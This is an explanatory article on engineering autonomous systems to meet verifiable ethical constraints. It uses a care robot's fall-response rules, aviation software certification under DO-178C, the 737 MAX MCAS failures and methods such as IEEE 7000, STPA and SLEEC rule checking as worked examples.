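# Systems engineering of ethical autonomous systems: designing for verifiable constraints

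## What does it mean to design a machine to an ethical constraint?

Systems engineering of ethical autonomous systems is the practice of building machines that act on their own within ethical and legal limits, and of showing people other than the designers that the limits hold. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, self-piloting aircraft, care robots and some weapons. A constraint is a limit on behaviour that must hold whatever the system's goal. Engineers have always worked to physical limits, such as a maximum load, but ethical limits usually come to them in words written without machines in mind.

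A care robot may find its user lying on the kitchen floor, offer to call for help, and be told no. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) works through this case with a real prototype, a wheeled robot with an arm. The ALMI project set up the robot to help a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta, and to raise the alarm after a fall.

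Two principles apply, and they conflict. "Respect autonomy" suggests leaving the user alone, while "prevent harm" suggests calling anyway. Neither is precise enough for an engineer to test. By contrast, an example specification in NASA's systems engineering handbook asks for a red flag on a safety pin, stencilled "Remove Before Flight", which an inspector can check by looking at the pin. Respect for autonomy can't be checked by inspecting a part. To make either principle testable, someone has to state events (a detected fall, a spoken refusal), conditions (the user is awake and able to answer) and deadlines (the call goes out within four minutes). The principle then becomes a requirement, a statement of what a system must do or not do that is precise enough to check.

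Translating an ethical principle into checkable rules loses some of its meaning. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) use "proxy" for the checkable thing that stands in for a principle, as a user's assent stands in for autonomy. They acknowledge that a set of rules about privacy need not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. A refusal on the kitchen floor is a similarly imperfect proxy for autonomy, since it might express a settled wish, embarrassment or concussion.

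The engineer also cannot look up which principle should win. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues report a trial in which five ethicists judged the decisions of a program that gave ethical advice. Their agreement with the program ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the subject, and was lowest on whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. The panel was tiny, but the care robot faces almost the same question, so whoever writes the requirement is recording a decision that some informed people would reject.

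### The V-model, and two ways to be wrong

Engineers make that decision early in a longer sequence, which they usually draw as a letter V. The left arm runs downwards from the needs of users to requirements for the whole system, then to an architecture that divides the work among parts, then to a specification for each part. Building happens at the bottom. The right arm climbs back up as engineers assemble the parts and test them, checking the result at each level against what they wrote at the same level on the way down. Applied to the care robot, the levels might look like this:

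| Level | What engineers write on the way down | What they check on the way up |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Fallen users get help; users who refuse help keep their say | The finished robot serves real users in a real home |
| System requirements | After a fall, call within four minutes unless a responsive user refuses | The whole robot meets the deadline and honours the refusal |
| Architecture | Fall detector, speech system and phone link each get a share of the four minutes | The assembled parts pass signals correctly and in time |
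| Components | The fall detector reports a person on the floor within a set number of seconds | The detector meets that figure on its own |

In *Vee Life Cycle Model*, Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues list formal reviews on the way down the left arm of the Vee, including one of the requirements before detailed design starts and a later one that releases the design for building. They also draw an arrow pointing back up the left arm, because engineers should keep returning to the users while the design is still on paper. They warn that a team that doesn't properly understand what users need may build a system that solves the wrong problem.

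That warning is why engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that those requirements are the right ones. NASA ties verification to each "shall" statement in the specification, and validation to the intended purpose in the intended environment. Either check may use a test, an analysis, an inspection or a demonstration, so the technique doesn't distinguish them. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) add that engineers can apply both checks to the requirements before any product exists, asking whether they are correct and complete and whether they represent what the customer needs.

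Calinescu and colleagues start with a rule that a care robot must call for help after a fall unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call. An unconscious person cannot assent, so a robot that obeyed this rule perfectly would leave an unconscious user on the floor and still pass verification against the rule. Calinescu and colleagues found the fault by comparing the rules with the robot's purpose, and they fixed it by applying the ban only to a responsive user. The mistake is easy to repeat, though. In the same paper, they describe a run-time safeguard for the corrected rule that blocks the call unless the user assents, which, read literally, brings the fault back.

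Verification finds the opposite failure, in which the requirement is sound but the machine doesn't meet it. In another example, the design team lets the robot finish its current task before it reacts to an emergency. An automatic checker returns the exact sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients and the robot calls for help too late.

Both checks also need a stated operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the care robot, this might be a flat on one floor with one resident, ordinary indoor light and a working phone line. Results from that flat are weak evidence of how the robot would behave in a house with stairs and dogs. The evidence from all these checks and the argument connecting it make up the system's assurance, the justification for confidence in it. An authority certifies the system when it formally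 accepts that the system meets the rules for its use.

### What a constraint binds

People use "ethical constraint" for limits on rather different things, and the evidence that would satisfy an outsider differs too.

An ethical constraint may apply to the design process. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Engineering Policy Centre identifies challenges for the development of autonomous systems* calls for mechanisms in the design process that make decisions collective, reflective and transparent. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the international engineering association IEEE, sets out a model process for addressing ethical concerns during design. An auditor can check compliance from minutes and records without running the robot, but a firm could comply in full and still ship the faulty fall rule.

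A constraint on behaviour applies to what the machine itself does. For example, the machine must not place a call if a responsive user has refused the call. The evidence that a machine meets such a constraint consists of tests, proofs and records of operation.

A constraint on people specifies who must approve, supervise or answer for what the machine does. Tony Gillespie, a British engineer who has advised the United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons, described one in a discussion recorded in the Smeatonian Society's *Ethical Issues Associated with the Increasing Use of AI and Autonomy* (2020). He said a UN group had concluded that where no human checks a machine's decisions, responsibility falls by default on the design engineer who developed the decision-making algorithms. This is a society's record of one speaker's summary, not treaty text, and others at the discussion expected that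 the "designer" would in practice be a company. But the reasoning explains why engineers took an interest, since an engineer who may have to answer for a decision wants to know in advance what the machine is permitted to decide.

Testing the machine can show only whether it stays within the limit on its behaviour. The design process affects whether anyone thinks to ask about the unconscious user, and liability gives them a reason to ask.

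### Limits that people set, and machines that reason

Designing a machine to stay within ethical limits is different from designing it to reason about ethics. Most later writers use the philosopher James Moor's version of this distinction. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor describes an implicit ethical agent as one with ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that checks the balance and caps the daily withdrawal. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a situation and works out what to do, including when principles conflict.

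Both kinds of care robot exist, at least in research. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a robot that reminds a resident to take medication. A separate ethical layer rates each available action using rules, expected utilities, expert opinions and a setting for the robot's "character", then recommends the most acceptable one. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), by contrast, nine rules constrain a robot that takes patients through exercises. One rule has the robot encourage a patient who does fewer repetitions than expected. In the kitchen case, the reasoning robot would weigh the refusal against the chance of a broken hip and might call anyway, while the constrained robot would apply an answer that people had settled months before.

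In 2009, Moor wrote that aiming only for implicit agents was "to be content with too little". The objection he took most seriously, that computers lack common-sense knowledge, has since lost some of its force. Better reasoning does not remove a separate worry about assurance. An outsider can read a rule and object to it, but checking the medication robot means examining its scores and how they combine. Those scores also contain moral judgements. The robot's designers, for example, treated an immediate report to the care worker as equivalent to disobeying the resident.

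The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is not sharp. Winfield and colleagues describe an experimental robot that guards a prisoner and reasons about which actions are forbidden, permitted or obligatory, in a logic that engineers can formally verify. They also note that researchers still dispute which machines count as explicit agents, and Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) devote *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* to the question. For assurance, it is more useful to ask whether people outside the design team can find out what the limits are and check that they hold.

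### Where the subject came from

Safety engineers were accustomed to demanding evidence before a system went into use. They usually started from an agreed idea of harm, but found that this covered only some of the ethical questions autonomous systems raise. Menon and Alexander, summarising the position of a working group on the safety of such systems, observe that there is often no consensus on which behaviour is ethically appropriate, and that ethics includes matters beyond safety, such as environmental impact.

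Machine ethics came from philosophy and computer science, mostly after 2000. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes an early program that derived general rules from training cases in medicine and gave advice instead of acting. For example, if a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life, the accepted course was to try to change the patient's mind. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the first practical proposal for an "ethical governor", a mechanism that inhibits a robot's unethical actions, but he did not test it on real robots. By 2019, Winfield and colleagues counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories and with very limited ethics.

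The debate on autonomous weapons made this question urgent and brought in a body of law that already bound the people involved. Gillespie came to the debate from radar, avionics and research on autonomous systems at the UK Ministry of Defence. *Systems Engineering for Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Gillespie, 2019) aims to give practical help to engineers who transfer decisions from people to machines. It places the design cycle in the context of human decision-making and of changing law and ethics, and develops systems engineering methods from weapons work for civil uses as well. It also works through the limits that international law puts on lethal autonomous weapons. The library summary of the book contrasts this practical approach with debates about which ethical theory or moral code a machine should follow.

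*From Ethical Principles to the Ethically-Informed Engineering of Autonomous Systems*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's report on a January 2021 workshop, found many sets of high-level principles but little mature guidance on how engineers should apply them. Five years later, Calinescu and colleagues still list translating principles into technical specifications as an open challenge.

### Words a machine can sense

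Engineers can verify a constraint only if they can tie its terms to something the machine can sense. Townsend and colleagues point out that if a robot cannot recognize faces, nobody can write a usable rule that depends on facial recognition. Their example robot, which helps people dress, can have rules about falls because the user wears a smart watch that detects them.

The words "person", "consent" and "hostile" are all hard to connect to sensor data. A camera delivers pixels, and a program has to work out which of them show a person. That program is now usually a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data, and in most cases it is a neural network. Its engineers never wrote down what a person on a floor looks like, so a tester has no definition to check it against and can only try more pictures. A microphone can pick up the word "no", but according to *When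 Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a study of consent between people and robots, the robot must also understand whether the person has the capacity to consent and make sure they have the information they need. A blow to the head puts that capacity in doubt. Hostility is even harder to detect because it concerns what somebody intends, and no sensor measures intention.

A proof that the care robot obeys its fall rule is therefore a proof about signals. It can establish that the robot holds off calling whenever one signal indicates that the user is responsive and another indicates that the user has not assented. It does not establish whether the signals correctly describe the person on the floor, or whether assent was a good stand-in for autonomy.

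Making a rule more humane tends to widen the gap. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a healthcare robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but opens them even then if the user is highly distressed. Each exception addresses a reasonable concern but adds a state that the system has to detect. Detection raises further concerns. A camera that can detect a fall can also capture someone dressing, and Townsend and colleagues point out that software for recognising distress may create a legal duty to tell the user about it. The corrected fall rule also adds to what the robot must do, because it now has to ask "Are you okay?" and use a learned component to judge whether anyone responded. Calinescu and colleagues accept that some projects will never reach a stable set of rules and capabilities. They argue that those projects should stop, and they count stopping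 as a good result.

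## How does aviation show that software is safe enough to fly?

Airliner designers have had an agreed answer for decades to how much evidence is enough, which designers of care robots still lack. Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, its maker must satisfy an authority, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the more harm a dangerous failure could do, the rarer it will be. Four industry documents describe the usual way of doing this. ARP4761A covers safety assessment, ARP4754B the development of the aircraft and its systems, DO-178C software, and DO-254 electronic hardware. The FAA accepts them as one way of meeting its regulations, but they are not law, and a maker can propose another way.

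### One function, from the wing to the code

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise just after landing. They cut the wing's lift, so the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. If they rose shortly before touchdown, the aircraft could hit the ground hard enough to kill people on board.

The safety assessment starts before anyone writes code. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft if each function stopped working or worked at the wrong moment. Spoilers that stay down lengthen the landing run, while spoilers that come up on the approach could destroy the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts such failures into five classes of severity and limits how often each may occur. The class also determines the design assurance level, which sets how much evidence the software needs. Rapita Systems,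 which sells avionics testing tools, counts the DO-178C objectives at each level.

| Severity | What the failure could do | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Kill or seriously injure a few people, or overload the crew so badly that nobody can rely on them | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
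| Major | Add significantly to the crew's workload, or cause distress and perhaps injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Add slightly to the crew's workload, or cause some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation needed | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience passengers | No limit | E | 0 |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the strictest figure, one in a billion per flight hour, from a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at one in a billion, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of suffering a given catastrophic failure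 at least once in 30 years.

An aircraft design is normally unacceptable if a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single part will fail on any flight. Parts that might fail together, such as two sensors that could ice up in the same cloud, count as one part unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

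That rule shapes the next step, when engineers follow ARP4754B to divide the aircraft's requirements among its parts. Suppose the spoiler computer raises the spoilers when the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are spinning. Pilots arm the spoilers before landing, so a single weight sensor stuck on "landed" would raise them during the approach. The team therefore adds a requirement, which no airline asked for, that two independent sensors must agree before the computer treats the gear as loaded. The wheel-speed signal needs the same protection.

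A second sensor helps only if the first one's failure is detected. Suppose each sensor sticks on "landed" about once in 100,000 hours, and an automatic check finds a stuck sensor within ten hours. The chance that one sensor has already failed unnoticed is then at most about one in 10,000. Multiplying that by the other sensor's failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour gives 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA uses the same two figures to illustrate how long a hidden failure may last.

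According to LDRA, another maker of testing tools, engineers then derive a level from the severity of the failure and pass it down to the hardware and software that carry out the function. The spoiler function is level A, and its software normally is too. ARP4754B also lets a team use two independently developed parts at level B, on the reasoning that a mistake in one would not be enough to cause the accident. If the team puts the logic into a custom chip instead of a program, DO-254 applies and uses the same scale of levels.

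Under DO-178C, the software team writes requirements for the whole program, refines them until a programmer can code directly from them, and then writes the code. Reviewers check each stage against the one above it. The engineering software company Ansys explains that, for some objectives, the reviewer must be someone who did not produce the item. According to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, 43 of DO-178C's 71 objectives concern verification.

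Engineers also record the links between requirements, code and tests, and follow them in both directions. Starting from "the spoilers must not rise in flight", a reviewer should be able to find the code that implements the requirement and the tests that exercise that code. If either is missing, the team has left something out. Starting from a line of code, the reviewer should be able to get back to a requirement. Code with no requirement may be left over from an earlier project or be a feature that a programmer thought useful. Either way, nobody has assessed what it could do to the aircraft, so the team deletes it, or writes a requirement for it and sends that to the safety engineers. An outsider can use this record to find where the code implements a given limit without understanding the whole program.

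### What the tests reached

Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Engineers call this measure structural coverage, and the required coverage gets stricter as the level rises. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. At level A, testers must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

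The spoiler rule is a decision with three conditions, "A and (B or C)". A means that the pilot has armed the spoilers, B that the gear is carrying weight, and C that the wheels are spinning. Three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: armed | B: weight on gear | C: wheels spinning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Spoilers rise |
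| FTF | False | True | False | Spoilers stay down |
| TFF | True | False | False | Spoilers stay down |
| TFT | True | False | True | Spoilers rise |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the result changes, so this pair isolates the arming switch. TTF and TFF isolate the weight on the gear in the same way, and TFT and TFF isolate the spinning wheels. The more conditions a decision has, the more tests this method avoids. LDRA puts the minimum at one test more than the number of conditions, so a decision with six conditions could need as few as seven tests, instead of 64 to cover every combination. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives certification authorities a five-step way to evaluate a coverage claim by hand.

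Full coverage doesn't prove that the code is right. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests give the same results as before, and they still achieve full MC/DC on the faulty version. But the faulty version raises the spoilers whenever the wheels are spinning, even if the pilot hasn't armed them, and this happens on every take-off run. A test with A false and C true would catch the mistake. A tester working from the requirement "never raise the spoilers unless the pilot has armed them" would probably write that test, but one aiming only for 100% coverage might not.

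That is why engineers measure coverage after testing against the requirements, to look for gaps. If no test has reached a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program. Coverage also depends on programmers having written the decisions out explicitly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a neural network.

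### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

Running the software long enough to measure its failure rate would be simpler. Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for T hours without a failure is then e^(−λT). If λ were 3/T, that chance would be about 5%. So after T hours with no failures, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T.

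To support a claim of 10⁻⁹, T has to be 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate those hours, and it would have to do so with no failures and no changes to the software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait would be about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

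They also considered several ways around the problem. One is to speed up the tests, but flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second and tends to use its computer's full capacity, which leaves little room to go faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheaper and faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible, but they add that it is then doubtful whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted.

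Another way is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program. They calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Redundancy works well for hardware, but programmers seem to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Three teams could each write a version of a program, and the computer could act on the majority answer. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A certifier who accepts two level B parts in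 place of one level A part relies on a similar assumption about how people make mistakes, and no feasible amount of testing can confirm it at the failure rates that matter.

The FAA regards exhaustive testing of complex systems as impossible or impractical, so it lets makers rely on development assurance instead. Development assurance is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. An earlier edition of DO-178 considered ways to estimate the probability of software errors and found none trustworthy, so the standard gives no failure rate for software. Level A therefore means that the software met 71 objectives, not that anyone measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

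### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing had added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one per flight. On both flights, that sensor sent a false signal, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crews lost control.

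Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major. Major failures are allowed a probability of up to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the ban on single failures applies only when the result would be catastrophic. A design that relied on one sensor was therefore acceptable under that classification.

The classification rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with their normal controls, and follow an existing procedure if it continued. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in a September 2019 report. Boeing had tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the movement of the tail surface, not the sensor fault behind it. On the real flights, the sensor fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude, while the nose kept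 dropping.

The software did what its requirements said, so this was a failure of validation, and better coverage would not have exposed it. The method is vulnerable here because so much depends on the choice of severity class. Moving a failure from catastrophic to major relaxes its probability limit by a factor of 10,000 and lifts the ban on single failures. A judgement about how quickly pilots will react can be enough to change the class. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. The analysis may count the crew's response as successful if they can recognise the warning and the response does not overload them.

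The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the tail surface farther than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA also required new training, including time in a simulator.

The rules for assessment also changed. Following an instruction from Congress in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, the FAA's guidance now puts more weight on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and not to use the crew's response as a substitute for sound design. A rule that the FAA published the same week, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardises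 the criteria for assessing systems, including flight controls. These changes were only partly a response to the crashes, since the FAA also drew on recommendations that working groups had made as early as 2010.

### Does a good process make a good product?

Critics of DO-178C also object that the standard mostly produces evidence about how people worked, and that careful people can still write a faulty program. This objection would hold even if every requirement were correct.

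Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded on all n projects that used it, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next project is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance is 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the new system misses its target. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because the formula depends on the new project being similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between software projects.

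In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini recalled their summary of the official position, which some people had called a caricature. In that summary, authorities demand a very low probability of failure, accept that nobody can prove it, and certify the software by some other, insufficient method. By then, some people were using the pair's argument to defend the standard, saying that its writers were right not to ask for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ if nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, replying that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. They also argued that good practice is evidence that a program may contain no relevant faults, which is different from evidence for a particular failure rate. The dispute continues, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes the expensive analyses that support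 claims of extreme improbability as "so often wrong".

The critics are right about the number, but an authority still has to decide whether an aircraft may fly. One option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that let nobody assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Such mechanisms are harder to arrange for flight controls, which an aircraft needs continuously and cannot shut down.

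Another answer is to keep the argument but make it about the product. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and industry developed a set of three "Overarching Properties" for this purpose, which Michael Holloway of NASA explained in a 2019 report:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the engineers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the finished item does what the engineers defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
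- **Innocuity:** anything in the item that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

A maker would argue, with evidence, that its product has all three properties. That evidence could include the results of DO-178C, or other evidence where the standard doesn't fit well. The properties are largely familiar. Intent is close to validation, correctness is close to verification, and innocuity covers code that a reviewer can't trace up to any requirement.

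For MCAS, an argument for intent would have needed an explicit claim that crews could cope with a false sensor reading while several alarms were going off. A reviewer could then have asked for the simulator session that Boeing never ran, though perhaps nobody would have. An inspector with a list of 71 objectives knows when the work is complete, but the value of an open argument depends on how hard someone tries to find flaws in it. The three properties do not supply a failure rate either, and the 3 billion hours of testing are still infeasible.

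## How does an ethical principle become a testable requirement?

An aviation team can start from a hazard that everyone recognises, such as spoilers rising in flight, and work down to the code. A team building a care robot must first turn "respect autonomy" into something it can test. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives two reasons why this is hard. People find it very difficult to write requirements for behaviour that seems obviously reasonable to them in the moment. A robot out in the world also affects bystanders, whom engineers of more confined machines rarely had to consider.

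Engineers can turn a value into a requirement in at least three ways. IEEE 7000 starts from what stakeholders value, STPA starts from the losses they want to avoid, and SLEEC elicitation starts from ethical principles and the abilities of a particular machine.

### Values, losses and principles

Under IEEE 7000, the design team first describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. The team then asks those people, or others who can speak for them, what they could gain or lose. It examines the answers using several ethical theories, looking at consequences, duties and effects on character. The team ranks the resulting values, derives "ethical value requirements" from them, and uses these to derive requirements for the system.

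A resident might say that she doesn't want strangers walking into her home. The team could record this under autonomy, derive a requirement that residents can refuse a visit, and specify that the robot asks before it calls anyone. Some requirements may apply to the care company instead of the robot, such as training for the staff who answer the calls. An auditor can trace the specification back to the resident's remark, but IEEE 7000 does not prescribe a language for writing rules.

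Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for safety engineering. The analysts begin with losses, meaning anything the stakeholders refuse to accept, so a loss of dignity can stand on the list beside a loss of life. Next they identify hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those losses. They draw a diagram of who controls what, and then take each control action in turn and ask how it could cause a hazard. An analysis of the care robot's emergency call might look like this:

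| How the call could go wrong | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't call | An unconscious user lies on the floor without help | The robot must call if a fallen user does not respond |
| The robot calls | Strangers enter the home of a user who refused help | The robot must not call if a responsive user refuses |
| The robot calls too late | Help arrives after the injury has become worse | The robot must call within four minutes of the fall |
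| The robot ends the call too soon | The ambulance crew has no address | The robot must stay on the line until the operator confirms the address |

Finally, the analysts look for causes, such as a robot that wrongly registers a groan as an answer. STPA is good at exposing failures to act, because the analysts have to consider what happens if the robot does nothing. But it covers only the losses someone has listed. If nobody had mentioned the resident's wish to be left alone, the table would not include the second row.

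BS 8611, the British Standards Institution's guide to the ethical design of robots (published in 2016, revised in 2023), can be used near the start of any of these routes. It describes ethical hazards, including deception, loss of privacy and over-reliance on the robot, and explains how to assess and reduce the risks. Like STPA, it starts from harm, but it does not take designers through each control action or give them a format for the final rule. Townsend and colleagues use it as one of many sources of principles for the SLEEC route.

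SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. In the method that Townsend and colleagues describe, carers, lawyers, ethicists, users and engineers first agree which principles matter for a given robot, then choose proxies for each principle and match them to the robot's capabilities. For their dressing robot, autonomy has two proxies, the user's assent and the user's instructions, and voice recognition serves both. Capabilities can also create problems. For example, a motion sensor that uses a camera raises more serious privacy concerns than one that uses infrared or ultrasound.

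The group then writes a simple rule and looks for principles that it harms. The simple version of the curtain rule, for instance, served autonomy but harmed privacy, so the group added an exception for undress. It then added an exception for distress because a refusal might badly upset the user. At each step the group recorded which principles the rule served and which it harmed. The final version serves autonomy and psychological health but harms privacy.

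Someone who wasn't involved can read that record and disagree with it. The rule is also more precise than IEEE 7000 or STPA requires, so a computer can check it. But like the other routes, the method depends on who takes part, because somebody has to think of the distressed user.

### Writing the rules

A SLEEC rule has the form "when *trigger* then *response*", optionally with a time limit, a condition on the trigger and one or more "unless" clauses, which engineers call defeaters. The trigger and the response are events, which happen at an instant. The conditions use measures, which are readings the robot can take when it needs them. Event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a small letter. If several defeaters apply, the outermost one takes precedence, so distress overrides undress in the curtain rule.

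Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for the ALMI care robot:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied, in which case RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents, in which case no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

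A defeater that names no response only cancels the rule. If R3's defeater were of this kind, the robot would be free to call or not when the user withholds assent. Instead, R3's defeater bans the call. The stakeholders evidently wanted a refusal to count for something, and leaving the robot free to ignore it would give it little weight. The ban also brings R3 into conflict with R2.

### A fall, a refusal and a fire

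The conflict depends on the exact meaning of "within". *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines "within *t* minutes" of a trigger at time *s* as the interval from *s* to *s* + *t*, including both ends. The robot can satisfy a rule that requires an action within *t* minutes by acting at any moment in that interval, but if a rule forbids the action within *t* minutes, the robot must not act at any moment in it.

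Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call. R3 then bans calls from minute 0 to minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute *a*, R2 requires a call between *a* and *a* + 2. The ban covers that whole period if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall, because *a* + 2 is then no more than 4.

| Alarm sounds at | R2 requires a call between | When the robot may call |
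|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Minutes 0 and 2 | Never |
| Minute 1 | Minutes 1 and 3 | Never |
| Minute 2 | Minutes 2 and 4 | Never |
| Minute 3 | Minutes 3 and 5 | After minute 4, up to minute 5 |

In the first three rows, the robot breaks a rule whatever it does. In the last row, it obeys both rules, but the result is still worrying because it waits for more than a minute beside a person on the floor while the smoke alarm sounds.

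Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute as one way to resolve the conflict. R2 always allows two minutes, so the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time. This works for a single fall, but after the first minute no rule forbids the call, even if there is no fire and the user is still saying no. The stakeholders had protected a refusal for four minutes, and the change removes three of those minutes in every case, although the conflict is rare.

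An exception for fire in R3 would work if there was already smoke when the user fell, but not if the smoke came a minute later, because under the definitions that Feng and colleagues use, the robot checks a rule's conditions when its trigger occurs. Under the same definitions, a rule applies afresh each time its trigger occurs. If the fall detector reports the same person again after a minute, a new ban begins as the old one ends, and the two together can again use up the whole two minutes that R2 allows. The engineers would need to decide whether HumanOnFloor means "a person has just fallen" or "a person is still on the floor", though they probably didn't see this as an ethical question when they named the event.

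### The user who cannot answer

R3 also leaves an unconscious user without help, because someone who cannot answer has not assented. The repaired rule, labeled R3′ by Calinescu and colleagues, corrects both faults. It requires a call within four minutes of a fall, unless the user is responsive *and* does not assent, in which case it bans calls for one minute.

The repair relies on a new sensing ability, userResponsive, and sensing errors have moral consequences. If the robot mistakes a voice on the television for the user's answer, it may classify an unconscious user as responsive but not assenting. The ban then lasts a minute, but the duty to call doesn't return afterwards, because the defeater has replaced it. The duty also doesn't return if a user says "I'm fine" and loses consciousness two minutes later, unless the robot reports a new fall or the team writes another rule.

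### Two ways to check the rules

Someone might notice these faults by reading three rules, but the full ALMI set has 39. Two software tools check for such faults. They examine only the rules, before anyone enforces them in operation, as in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, or tries to prove that a robot's design obeys them.

SLEEC-TK compares the rules in pairs. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025) describes its underlying framework. The tool translates each rule into a process that responds to events as a clock ticks, then uses model checking, an automatic search of every state the processes can reach. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both rules, and a redundancy if obeying one rule always means obeying the other. These checks are enough to find the conflict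 between R2 and R3.

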